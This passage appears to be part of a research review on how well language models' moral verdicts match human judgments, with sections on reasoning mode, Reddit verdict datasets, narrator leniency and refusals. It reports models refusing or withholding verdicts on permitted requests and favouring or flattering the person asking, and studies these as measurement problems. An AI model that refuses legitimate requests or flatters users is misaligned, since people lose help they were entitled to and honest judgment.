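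Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, avoided that problem by testing each model with reasoning turned on and off. The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Each judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. Reasoning changed the verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. Some of these changes may be noise, because a model's three answers in the same mode differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios.

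The small changes are roughly what Takemoto's curve predicts for very large models, but Madur's scenarios have no human verdicts, so the results measure how often models agree with one another, not with people. A model that changed 9% of its verdicts could have moved closer to people or further away. Agreement among the five models was nearly identical in the two modes, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure similar to Fleiss' kappa) of 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it.

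On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed without reasoning, turning reasoning on raised the average number of agreeing pairs of models from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Madur treats this as only suggestive, because the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Madur also picked these scenarios because the models had disagreed about them, so some of that disagreement was due to chance and would probably have shrunk if the models had answered again without reasoning. The same effect would explain why, on 4 of the 79 scenarios where all five models had agreed, one model disagreed with the other four after reasoning.

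The models also reasoned by very different amounts in Madur's "thinking" setting. Claude wrote an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer, about a sentence or two, while Qwen wrote 2,639. Claude may have kept nearly all its verdicts because it hardly reasoned. But the amount of reasoning doesn't explain everything, since GPT-5.5 changed 6% of its verdicts with 84 tokens and Gemini changed 1% with 532.

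Madur tested whether models' verdicts depend on personal features like those the Moral Machine varies. In ten sets of three scenarios that differed only in details such as a person's race, age or occupation, DeepSeek's verdict depended on those details in three sets without reasoning and in one set with it. GPT-5.5 and Qwen went from two sets to one. These counts are tiny, but if reasoning does make models less sensitive to who the people are, its effect on $D$ would depend on the model. Reasoning would bring a model closer to people if the model's preferences for women or high-status characters were stronger than people's, and push it further away if they were already as weak.

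## Agreement with verdicts from online communities

On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people judge conflicts that others say they are having, such as whether it was rude to close the door on a salesman before he could speak. People bring the same kind of question to chatbots, so the forum is closer to everyday use than the Moral Machine, whose visitors judged emergencies that hardly anyone will ever face. The forum's voters often disagree, so researchers have to decide what counts as agreement between a model and a divided crowd.

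### How the forum reaches a verdict

A poster tells the story in the first person and usually ends by asking whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with one of five abbreviations, often followed by a reason. The last column shows how often voters used each abbreviation in 2,500 posts from 2018 and 2019 that Lourie and colleagues collected for Scruples.

| Label | Who is in the wrong | Share of votes |
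|---|---|---|
| YTA ("you're the asshole") | the poster | 29.8% |
| NTA ("not the asshole") | the other party | 54.4% |
| ESH ("everyone sucks here") | everyone involved | 4.8% |
| NAH ("no assholes here") | no one | 8.9% |
| INFO | undecided, because the voter wants more information | 2.1% |

Researchers turn these replies into a reference by taking the verdict of the top-ranked comment, taking the majority label, or keeping the share of votes for each label. The top comment can contradict the majority because readers may upvote it for being witty or early. The votes also aren't independent, because later voters can read earlier replies before they decide.

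The voters are not a representative sample of any wider public. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) describes a community of over 22 million members who are comfortable discussing personal matters online, and whose norms are probably Anglo-American because the forum is in English. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) showed posts from the community to 200 paid outsiders. Both the top comment and a model had blamed the poster, but 27% of the time the outsiders judged that the poster was not in the wrong.

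### Scruples and the whole distribution of votes

Scruples was the first large dataset of this kind, with 626,714 votes on 32,766 posts. Lourie and colleagues counted votes only from direct replies to a post, to keep them relevant and as independent as possible. Posters sometimes edit their stories in response to comments, so the team used the original text saved by a bot and dropped posts without a saved copy. Half the posts have eight votes or fewer, but some have thousands.

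Lourie and colleagues kept the share of votes for each label because they regarded disagreement as a real feature of moral opinion rather than noise. A predicted probability of 50% for a verdict can mean either that people will agree but the model can't predict which verdict they will choose, or that people will split evenly. To separate these two cases, they had some networks predict a range of possible splits instead of one.

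Their main score was cross-entropy,

$$-\sum_j q_j \log p_j$$

where $q_j$ is the share of voters who chose label $j$ and $p_j$ is the model's probability for it. The score is lowest when the two match. Their best 2020 network scored 1.030, and they estimated that the best possible score was 0.742. A forecast that ignored the story and always gave the overall shares in the table above would score about 1.13, if the typical post divides voters like the forum as a whole. On that estimate, the network had covered only about a quarter of the distance between ignoring the story and knowing exactly how people would split.

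### Matching a majority or matching a split

Suppose 60% of voters think the poster acted acceptably and 40% don't. A model could always give the majority verdict, or it could vary its answers so that 60% of them are "acceptable". Russo and colleagues measure how well a model reproduces the split with the absolute difference

$$\Delta = \left| P_{\text{human}}(\text{acceptable}) - P_{\text{model}}(\text{acceptable}) \right|$$

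which is 0 for a perfect match.

| Way of answering | Agreement with a single voter | Agreement with the majority label | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the majority verdict | 60% | 100% | 0.40 |
| "Acceptable" 60% of the time | 52% | 60% | 0 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0.10 |

No strategy does best on all three measures. The first is right for someone who wants one verdict that most people would accept, but it is the worst of the three for a researcher who wants to use the model in place of a survey. A coin flip has a low $\Delta$ here only because voters are nearly evenly divided, and it would do badly on a clear-cut case.

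### The pluralistic moral gap

Russo and colleagues started from 22,451 posts from July to December 2024 and kept only YTA and NTA votes. Models train on a lot of Reddit text and might recognise a post, so the team had GPT-4o mini retell each one without the forum's typical language. They asked the same model three times whether each retelling looked like it came from the forum, and kept the 7.2% that it never flagged. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 votes, about 32 each.

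To check that the retellings kept the originals' meaning, the team had 100 people answer multiple-choice questions about either the originals or the retellings. Between 86% and 92% of the answers about the retellings matched the most common answer about the originals. Some retellings still leave it unclear who is being judged. In one, a supervisor writes up her younger sister, a new cashier, for breaking a store rule, and their family objects. The models had to judge "the main actor", who could be either sister, while the voters knew who was asking.

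It is also unclear which way the votes lean. Russo and colleagues report that 63% of votes blame the poster and 27% don't, but the earlier version (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) has these figures the other way round. The earlier figures are more plausible, given the shares in Scruples.

Each model judged each dilemma as many times as there were votes. The table gives the average $\Delta$ at two temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

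| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models pooled | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| o1 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| o3-mini | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Mistral Large | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| DBRX | 0.34 | 0.38 |

These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are out of date. They show no clear effect of size. GPT-4o mini is presumably one of OpenAI's smaller models, yet it nearly matched o1 and did better than two open models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, was slightly further from the voters' verdicts than the other two. Most differences between models from the same developer were not statistically significant. OpenAI's models may have had an advantage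 because one of them wrote the retellings.

Raising the temperature brought every model's verdicts closer to the community's, often by more than the difference between two models from the same developer. As with dropout on the Moral Machine dilemmas, the less decisive answers were closer to people's but did not show better judgment.

The results at temperature 0 also give a rough estimate of how often a model sided with the majority. If a model always gives the same verdict on a dilemma, its $\Delta$ there is the minority's share of the votes when it sides with the majority, and the majority's share when it doesn't. The majority's share averaged about 75%, so GPT-4o mini would have sided with the majority on about 82% of the dilemmas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 68%. The true figures would be lower if the models' disagreements with the majority were mostly on divided dilemmas, where each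 one adds less to $\Delta$.

### Agreement by consensus level

Russo and colleagues sorted the dilemmas into five groups by consensus level, from 50–60% to 90–100%. The models' judgments were close to the voters' in the highest-consensus group and differed more as consensus fell. In the most divided group, the average $\Delta$ was about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the pooled models.

These numbers need reference points, which can be calculated by assuming 32 answers per dilemma and an even spread of consensus within each group.

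| Way of answering | Most divided group | All dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Always the majority verdict | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Coin flip | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| A second group of 32 forum voters | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| OpenAI's models | about 0.34 | 0.23–0.25 |
| All ten models pooled | about 0.30 | 0.22 |

Overall, the best single models were hardly closer to the voters than a coin flip or a judge who always gives the majority verdict. Unlike the coin flip, they did well on clear cases, but on evenly divided dilemmas they gave the same verdict in roughly 84% of their answers. Senthilkumar and colleagues found similar overconfidence in their large model.

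So a larger model that only gets better at predicting the majority verdict will improve its score against majority labels, but its $\Delta$ will stop falling at about 0.25. To reduce $\Delta$ further, it would also have to learn where people disagree and vary its answers accordingly.

The "gap" in the paper's title also refers to the values that people and models mention in their reasons. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of mentions by models and 35.2% by people. To steer the models, Russo and colleagues drew a random set of value weights for each answer, based on the values voters tend to mention on that topic, and told the model to judge by them. The average $\Delta$ fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and to 0.11 on 300 new dilemmas. Similar profiles built from six broad moral categories didn't help, so random variety alone can't explain the improvement.

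$\Delta$ fell to 0.05 for the most divided group, which is hard to believe. Even a model whose chance of each verdict exactly equalled the voters' split would miss by about 0.07 on average, because 32 independent answers rarely divide exactly as expected. Either the model's answers weren't independent or some errors cancelled out in the averaging.

### Posts from early 2025

Another way to avoid posts that a model has already seen is to use posts newer than its training data. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* used 2,939 posts from January to March 2025 and the forum's five labels to compare GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B with one another. Any two models gave the same verdict on 63% to 77% of posts, with an average of 71%. Qwen2.5 72B was the outlier, with a kappa between 0.32 and 0.44 with each of the others.

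These figures limit how well the models can agree with the forum. Two models can both match a reference verdict only on posts where they agree with each other. If they agree on a share $a$ of posts and match the reference on shares $x$ and $y$, then

$$x + y \le 1 + a.$$

With an average $a$ of 0.71, the four models can match the forum's verdicts, or any other set, on at most about 85% of posts on average. They would reach that limit only if one model in every disagreeing pair matched the verdict, so the real figure is probably well below it.

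*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used the 1,000 posts with the most voter disagreement from the same months. The table shows each model's verdicts when it judged the posts alone, in the first of three very similar runs.

| Model | NTA | YTA | ESH | NAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 6% | 9% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51% | 15% | 19% | 15% |
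| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 39% | 25% | 10% |

These shares mean that GPT-4.1 and Gemini agreed on at most 49% of the posts, so at least one of them differed from the forum's majority on at least a quarter of the posts. The models had similar standing at the time, so the gap between 77% and 27% probably comes from how their developers trained them rather than from a difference in general capability.

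Any agreement rate for Gemini on these posts would also depend heavily on the prompt. When Gemini was about to debate another model but had not seen that model's answer, it chose NTA for 51% or 52% of the posts, and those verdicts matched its solo ones only about 54% of the time.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested the effect of model size in debates. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters failed to reach agreement with its opponent in 28% to 31% of debates, compared with 8% to 15% for the 70-billion version. The smaller model reached agreement less often even though it changed its verdict more often, which suggests that it was less consistent.

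### Leniency toward the person asking

The forum sides with posters nearly twice as often as it blames them, so a model that clears most posters may just be predicting the usual outcome. To find out whether models favour posters, researchers need to compare the models' verdicts on posts where the forum cleared the poster with their verdicts on posts where it didn't.

Russo and colleagues made this comparison on the original posts, before rewriting. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become less similar. The divergence between voters and models was 0.12 when more than 90% of voters supported the poster, and above 0.35 when more than 90% blamed the poster. After rewriting, the two figures were 0.12 and 0.14. This is good evidence that the 2024 models favoured the person telling the story. However, the rewriting also removed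 the forum's typical phrases, so the result doesn't show which change reduced the difference.

Myra Cheng and colleagues study a broader tendency they call social sycophancy, which includes validating users, avoiding direct criticism of them and accepting their account of a situation. Their test, ELEPHANT, uses forum posts. When given opposite sides of the same conflict, models affirmed both in nearly half of cases, according to the summary in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*.

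Part of ELEPHANT uses only posts where the top comment blamed the poster. A model can disagree with the forum's verdict there only by being more lenient, so even random errors would look like favouritism. Isley and colleagues add that disagreeing with one top comment may be an honest difference of opinion.

They also tested the measures of tone by having a model rewrite human comments to engage more with the poster's perspective while still telling the poster they were wrong. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored as much more sycophantic. A new model that is more tactful than its predecessor could therefore get a worse sycophancy score even if its verdicts were the same.

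The form of the question also affects the verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*, four models judged 1,200 texts balanced to cover the different verdicts. They blamed the narrator alone 38.2% of the time when they had to choose a label, but only 9.2% of the time when they got just the story and wrote freely. Part of the drop comes from answers that took no side, but across all the changes of prompt, 1,715 verdicts moved from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and only 395 moved the other way. People who ask a chatbot for advice rarely give it a list of labels, so it is probably more lenient with them than its forced-choice verdicts suggest.

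When the researchers added a sentence in which the narrator claimed to have done nothing wrong, the models blamed the narrator 1.9 percentage points more often. The leniency therefore isn't simply deference to what the narrator wants to hear.

Isley and colleagues measured deference in newer models by giving them two versions of each story, one told by the poster and one by a neutral third person. A model scores 1 on a post if it is more lenient when the poster tells the story, 0 if it is harsher, and ½ if its verdict is the same. An average of 0.5 means that lenient and harsh shifts are equally common. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from 2025, scored 0.56, so lenient shifts outnumbered harsh ones by 12 percentage points.

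Together with the results on 2024 models, this suggests that favouritism toward the narrator has shrunk across model generations. The evidence is indirect because the studies used different measures. Isley and colleagues compared each model with itself, so a model that was too lenient in both versions of the story would still score 0.5. The newer models they tested could therefore be neutral about who is asking and still clear many people whom the forum blames.

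The improvement also seems easy to undo. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, as high as Llama 4 Scout's. Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models instead chose a verdict first and then reworded the answer to be more receptive, their scores stayed close to their original values, at 0.48 and 0.50.

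## Refusals, hedges and missing verdicts

Voters on r/AmItheAsshole can ask for more information instead of judging. Most tests of language models have no such option, but models still withhold some verdicts. An agreement rate covers only the scenarios on which the model gave a verdict. Two models can have different rates because they judged differently or because they skipped different scenarios. To tell which, you need to know each model's coverage, the share of scenarios on which it gave a usable verdict.

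### How a verdict goes missing

| What the model does | Example |
|---|---|
| Refuses | GPT-3.5 answers that, as an AI language model, it can't respond to the question |
| Hedges | An answer gives the case for both sides of a dilemma and stops there |
| Asks for more facts | An answer asks whether a seller knew about a fault before judging the sale |
| Gives an answer nobody can parse | Gemini Pro returns 60 ratings for a list of 68 situations |

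It is often hard to tell a refusal from a formatting error. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) tested a range of models on moral dilemmas and found that many apparent refusals were answers in the wrong format. When asked again, many models had answered every dilemma after one or two attempts, but a few kept failing. Small changes to the prompt had a fairly large effect on how many dilemmas a model answered.

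Searching for typical phrases doesn't reliably identify refusals. Scherrer and colleagues told models not to start an answer with "I cannot". Several small models copied those words from the instructions and continued with random text, so a search for the phrase would have counted their answers as refusals. PaLM 2 refused about 1% of the questions about clear-cut scenarios by returning an empty answer, which a search would have missed.

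A reply can hedge and still tell someone they were wrong, and Isley and colleagues list hedging among the features that make disagreement easier to accept. For *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline to answer when they should, three of the researchers checked the automatic coding by sorting 300 answers into full abstentions, partial abstentions and ordinary answers, and discussed every case on which they disagreed. A "partial" category would also suit moral answers that lean one way without committing.

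### What each treatment does to the score

Suppose an older model judges 1,000 scenarios and matches the majority label on 850, an agreement rate of 85%. A newer model judges only 700 of the same scenarios and matches the label on 630. Its agreement rate is 90% if researchers exclude the 300 scenarios it didn't judge, and 63% if they count those as disagreements.

| Treatment of the 300 missing verdicts | Newer model's agreement rate |
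|---|---|
| Drop them | 90% |
| Count them as disagreements | 63% |
| Replace them with coin flips | about 78% |
| Force the model to give a verdict | between 63% and 93% |

The newer model is either five points ahead of the older one or 22 points behind on the same set of answers, depending on how missing verdicts are scored. The range for forced verdicts assumes that forcing a verdict where the model gave none would not change its other 700 answers.

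Excluding missing verdicts raises the agreement rate if the model withheld them on scenarios where it would often have disagreed with the majority. This is likely, because a model has the most reason to hedge on scenarios that divide people, and the majority label is hardest to match on those scenarios.

Dropping refusals can also distort a model's measured preferences. If a model would spare the young in 70 of 100 Moral Machine dilemmas and the elderly in 30, its AMCE for age is 0.40 (ignoring the weighting by crossing signals). If it refuses half of the dilemmas in which it would have spared the elderly, it spares the young in 70 of the remaining 85, and the AMCE rises to 0.65. People's AMCE is 0.49, so the model now seems to favour the young more strongly than people do, although none of its verdicts changed.

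Some researchers avoid missing verdicts by reading the probabilities of the answer words. Coverage is then always 100%, even for a model that would almost never answer. For example, a model might put 99.5% of its probability on words that begin a refusal, 0.4% on "Yes" and 0.1% on "No". Rescaling the last two to add up to 100% makes the model seem to favour "Yes" by 80 to 20. This may well show which way the model leans, but its users would hardly ever see that verdict.

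Other researchers let the model write freely and have a second model code the answer. The coder can also refuse, so a verdict may be missing even when the model gave one. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used coders from two families, Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT. The Opus coder gave the same code to 99.9% of 2,269 answers when the researchers swapped the order of the options, but it refused to code 294 answers to two veterinary questions. The GPT coder coded all 294 and found that 291 took the same side and three were non-committal.

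### Forced verdicts in MoralChoice

Scherrer and colleagues built MoralChoice, a survey that combines a forced-choice prompt with a rule for filling in missing answers. It has 687 scenarios in which one action is clearly better, such as waiting for a pedestrian to cross, and 680 in which neither is, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. They gave it to 28 models, the smallest with 80 million parameters.

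On the clear scenarios, most models strongly favoured the better action, but only GPT-4 and Claude Instant 1.1 did so consistently. Six of the smallest models were much less certain than the rest. On the ambiguous scenarios, most models were split almost evenly between the two actions. But seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2, chose one action about 80% of the time on average, and these were mostly the larger models in their families.

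All of these verdicts were forced. Some commercial models declined a small set of scenarios when asked directly, so Scherrer and colleagues added instructions that limited the answer to the given options and banned openings such as "As an AI language model". With these instructions, the share of invalid answers was about 1% or less for most models and higher for the smaller ones. On the ambiguous scenarios, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and three small models still refused relatively often. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 usually referred to the scenario when they refused, while the small models mostly wrote just "I cannot".

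Scherrer and colleagues dropped invalid answers and estimated each preference from the valid ones. If a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question, they entered a preference of 0.5. Suppose a model always chooses the same action in four of the six forms and never gives a valid answer in the other two. Its average is

$$\frac{4 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5}{6} \approx 0.83,$$

which looks like mild doubt, although the model was completely consistent whenever it answered.

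The rule also lets a single stray answer have a large effect. On ambiguous scenarios, the researchers drew ten answers to each form. If all ten are refusals, the preference is 0.5, but if nine are refusals and one chooses an action, the preference for that action is 1. Invalid answers were rare for most models, so this probably matters little for them, but it could matter for the five that refused most.

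A preference near 0.5 can mean that a model rates the options about equally, that it refused, or that it didn't understand the question. OpenAI's three smallest models were uncertain on the clear scenarios because their answers changed with the wording and the order of the options. The other three uncertain models, from Google and BigScience, were fairly consistent across question forms but had no clear preference.

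Unlike the models, the annotators who labelled the survey's ambiguous scenarios could choose "Unsure", although they were told to give definite answers where possible. They identified which moral rules each action broke, not which action they would take, so their labels can't show whether the models' verdicts on these scenarios match people's.

Forcing a model to choose an option can also change its answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) tested this on a political questionnaire. Models answered differently when they weren't forced to choose, and their answers also changed with the method of forcing, with small changes in wording, and when they wrote open-ended replies. If the same is true of moral verdicts, a forced verdict depends partly on the instruction to choose. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), all eight models judged that Heinz,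 a man who steals a drug to save his dying wife, was justified, but only "when pressed to decide". In the standard trolley problem, seven chose to divert the trolley and one declined to choose.

### Comparing models with different coverage

Let a model give usable verdicts on a share $c$ of the scenarios and match the majority label on a share $a$ of those. If it had judged every scenario, and its existing verdicts had stayed the same, its agreement rate $A$ would have been somewhere in the range

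$$ca \;\le\; A \;\le\; ca + (1 - c).$$

The lower bound is the agreement rate if the model had disagreed with people on every scenario it skipped, and the upper bound is the rate if it had agreed on all of them. For the newer model in the example, $c = 0.7$ and $a = 0.9$, so the range is 63% to 93%. The range is always $1 - c$ wide, so researchers can narrow it only by getting more verdicts or by assuming something about the missing ones. The older model's 85% falls inside the range, so these figures don't establish which model would match people more often.

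The range is twice as wide for preferences, because an AMCE is $2p - 1$. If a model answers 80% of the dilemmas about age, the share in which it would spare the young is uncertain by 20 points, and its AMCE could be anywhere in a range 0.4 wide. For comparison, people's strongest preference in the Moral Machine has an AMCE of about 0.6.

Comparing the models only on the scenarios that both judged can help. Suppose the older model matched the label on 640 of the 700 scenarios that the newer one also judged. It then leads by 91.4% to 90.0%, although the newer model looked better when researchers dropped its missing verdicts. The 300 scenarios that the newer model skipped were harder for the older model, which matched the label on 210 of them, or 70%. To equal the older model's 850 matches overall, the newer model would have to match the label on 220 of those 300, or 73%.

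The 700 shared scenarios are the ones the newer model judged. If it skipped those where it was least confident, the comparison favours it, so even a small lead for the older model would be informative. But a lead of ten scenarios may be due to chance. For example, if the older model alone matched the label on 35 scenarios and the newer one alone on 25, that lead is only about 1.3 standard errors.

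Fewer scenarios have a verdict from every model as more models are compared. If ten models each withhold a verdict on a random 10% of scenarios, about 35% of the scenarios have a verdict from all ten. Researchers can compare models in pairs instead, but each pair then has its own set of scenarios, and the results may not produce a consistent ranking.

The easiest remedy is to report coverage alongside agreement, since anyone can then calculate the bounds. Comparing models on shared items requires the individual verdicts, so researchers have to publish those too.

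### Coverage in published studies

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) excluded two of its four models because of missing verdicts. The study compared the moral values that models endorse in a questionnaire with their ratings of 68 moral violations. The researchers ran each model 200 times. Each run had to produce exactly 100 ratings, and they discarded any run with a missing or off-scale rating.

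The researchers dropped the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 because its answers exceeded its length limit. Gemini Pro produced only three valid runs out of 200, and in 166 runs it returned the wrong number of ratings for the moral violations. Claude 2.1 produced 158 valid runs, and GPT-4 produced between 182 and 189 (the paper's text and table give different figures).

None of this shows that Gemini Pro was unwilling to judge, because a rule that requires 100 valid ratings in a row is very strict. If each rating were valid with probability 0.96, independently of the others, fewer than 2% of runs would pass. Gemini's errors probably weren't independent, but a study that asked for one rating at a time might have got usable verdicts on most items. The order of the tasks also mattered, as Claude lost 41 of 100 runs when the violations came first and only one when the questionnaire came first.

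Nunes and colleagues also dropped seven GPT-4 runs because the model had disagreed that it is better to do good than to do bad. That answer suggests inattention in a person and may in a model too, but the model's answer is also a verdict, so dropping these runs removes some of its most unusual moral answers.

The next table shows coverage for three studies that used Moral Machine dilemmas. Takemoto's 2023 study and *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) count usable answers to single dilemmas. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), which posed the dilemmas in several languages, counts usable sessions.

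| Study | Model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Takemoto, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 95% |
| | GPT-4 | 95% |
| | PaLM 2 | almost 100% |
| | Llama 2 7B | 80% |
| | Llama 2 13B | about 0% |
| *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* | Llama 2 13B | 0% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 91% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% |
| *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment* | GPT-4o | 94% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 86% |
| | Llama 2 | 93% |

The share of usable verdicts from Llama 2 ranges from zero to 93%, depending on the size of the model and the study. Takemoto suggests that the difference between the two sizes may come from their training data, architecture or complexity. Size alone can't explain it, because bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) calculated the preferences of Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from Llama 2, in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. Vicuna's different fine-tuning evidently led it to give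 verdicts, though its preferences were far from people's.

Takemoto left the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 out of his results because it answered almost nothing. Studies of how distance from human preferences changes with model size therefore describe only the models that answer. Takemoto's 2026 study publishes the valid response rate of each of its 75 configurations in an online table, but its analysis of size doesn't account for these rates. If smaller models had lower valid response rates, some of the trend could come from which dilemmas they skipped.

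Refusals can also depend on details that have little to do with how hard the dilemma is. In the persona study, researchers told models to answer as a particular kind of person. Llama 2 gave a verdict on 93% of dilemmas without a persona, but on 17% as a woman, 11% as a man, 7% as a conservative and 6% as a religious person. GPT-4o's rate stayed between 90% and 99%. A comparison of a "religious" Llama 2 with religious people would therefore be based on about one dilemma in 17.

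*Moral Safety in LLMs* reports a similar effect. When the prompt directly mentioned a person's demographic identity, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave no usable answer to 99.2% of a set of yes-or-no questions. When the prompt gave the identity as an easy puzzle, the figure fell to 3.4%. The model seems to have reacted more to the mention of the identity than to the question.

### Changes across model generations

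The newest models rarely withhold a verdict on forced questions. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B failed to answer at most 0.4% of the questions that mentioned identity directly, while the older Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters failed to answer 17%. But the 2024 version of GPT-4o failed as rarely as the newest models, and the two models with high rates were the smallest of those with public sizes. The difference could therefore come from size, developer or generation.

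Generations are easier to compare within the Llama family. The multilingual study excluded the whole Llama 2 family because it gave too few usable answers, while the Llama 3 models had some of the lowest rates of unusable sessions. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) assigned models a persona and counted their unjustified refusals on general language tasks. These refusals became rarer in newer versions of Llama and Qwen but were more common in Gemma 2 than in the first Gemma models. The paper concludes that the choice of model matters more than its size. These weren't moral questions, but the result fits the pattern on moral ones, where Gemma 2 was also an outlier.

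Newer models also seem more decisive when they do answer. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a measure like MoralChoice's and found that Llama 2 7B often split its answers between two actions, with many probabilities between 25% and 75%, while Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.1 mostly chose one action nearly every time. The paper suggests that preference training penalises non-committal answers, and that models develop "stronger, more fixed moral priors" as they get larger. The training explanation is plausible but untested, and the comparison does not separate model size from generation. Refusals would also make an older model look undecided in any study that scores missing answers as 0.5.

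When newer models give verdicts on more scenarios, the measured change in agreement depends on how researchers score missing verdicts. Suppose a model and its successor each match the majority on 85% of the scenarios they judge, but the older model judges 80% of the scenarios and the successor judges all of them. If researchers count missing verdicts as disagreements, agreement rises from 68% to 85%, entirely because the successor answers more often. If they drop missing verdicts, agreement stays at 85%, although the successor has probably improved, because its score includes the harder scenarios that the older model skipped.

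Models may answer fewer questions when a prompt lets them abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) allowed eight models to abstain on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When one of the options was correct, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, the two Gemini models on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra, which is newer than Sol, on 63%. The questions were factual, so the same models might abstain at different rates on moral dilemmas. Even so, the results show that a low refusal rate on a test that forces an answer is poor evidence of what a model does when it can abstain.

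A model can also refuse a request and still give a verdict. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that had a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of 14,650 such requests. In 57.5% of cases, they discussed why the rule might not deserve to be followed but still declined to help. A coder who marked all of these as refusals would lose any verdicts on the rules they contained.

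### When withholding is the better answer

Some scenarios don't contain enough facts to judge. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that few studies test whether models recognise this. They argue that a model that always gives a verdict can do well on standard tests but would fail in practice, where advisers often have to find out more first. On ETHICS, a model would lose points for asking for more context on items that Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also found incomplete.

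Scoring can be made to reward caution. Let a verdict that matches the label earn one point, a missing verdict earn nothing and a mismatch cost $\lambda$ points. A model that expects to match with probability $p$ gains from answering if

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

An agreement rate that counts missing verdicts as disagreements sets $\lambda$ to zero, so a model scores better by guessing than by withholding a verdict, however little it knows. In the worked example, the older model scores $850 - 150\lambda$ and the newer one $630 - 70\lambda$. The newer model scores higher only if $\lambda$ is above 2.75, meaning that a wrong verdict does more than 2.75 times as much harm as a right one does good. That is plausible when someone asks whether to report a friend to the police, but hard to believe when they ask whether they were rude to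 a waiter.

Stating such a rule doesn't make models follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested open models on factual questions, with prompts that specified how confident they had to be before answering. The abstention rate depended on how the prompt offered the option to abstain and hardly at all on the required confidence. Four models abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions, and demanding more confidence raised their rates by at most 3.4 percentage points. The researchers calculated that a rule based on properly calibrated confidence, with a 50% threshold, would on average have answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, so models that abstain on nearly everything give up many answers they could have got right.

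People who ask for advice still have to act, and an adviser who never takes a side doesn't help them decide. This is a good objection to models that withhold verdicts on everything, but not to models that do so only when a decisive fact is missing. Either kind of model can have a high rate of withheld verdicts. To tell them apart, researchers can remove the decisive fact from a scenario and check whether the model withholds its verdict more often.

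The Arctic study similarly replaced the correct option with a wrong one, which made abstaining the right choice. All eight models abstained more often, but the average rise was only five points and was statistically clear for just two models. Abstention rates varied far more than this between models, so abstention mostly reflected a model's general tendency to abstain rather than the particular question.

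Models seem able to say what is missing when asked. Kilov and colleagues had 590 people compare six models' answers to moral scenarios with answers from members of the public. Four of the models were significantly better than the public at identifying further information that might matter, and the other two did about as well. DeepSeek V3 had the largest advantage, but its estimated chance of beating the human answer was only about 55%. The prompt asked for missing information, so the result doesn't show that a model would withhold a verdict without being told to look for gaps.

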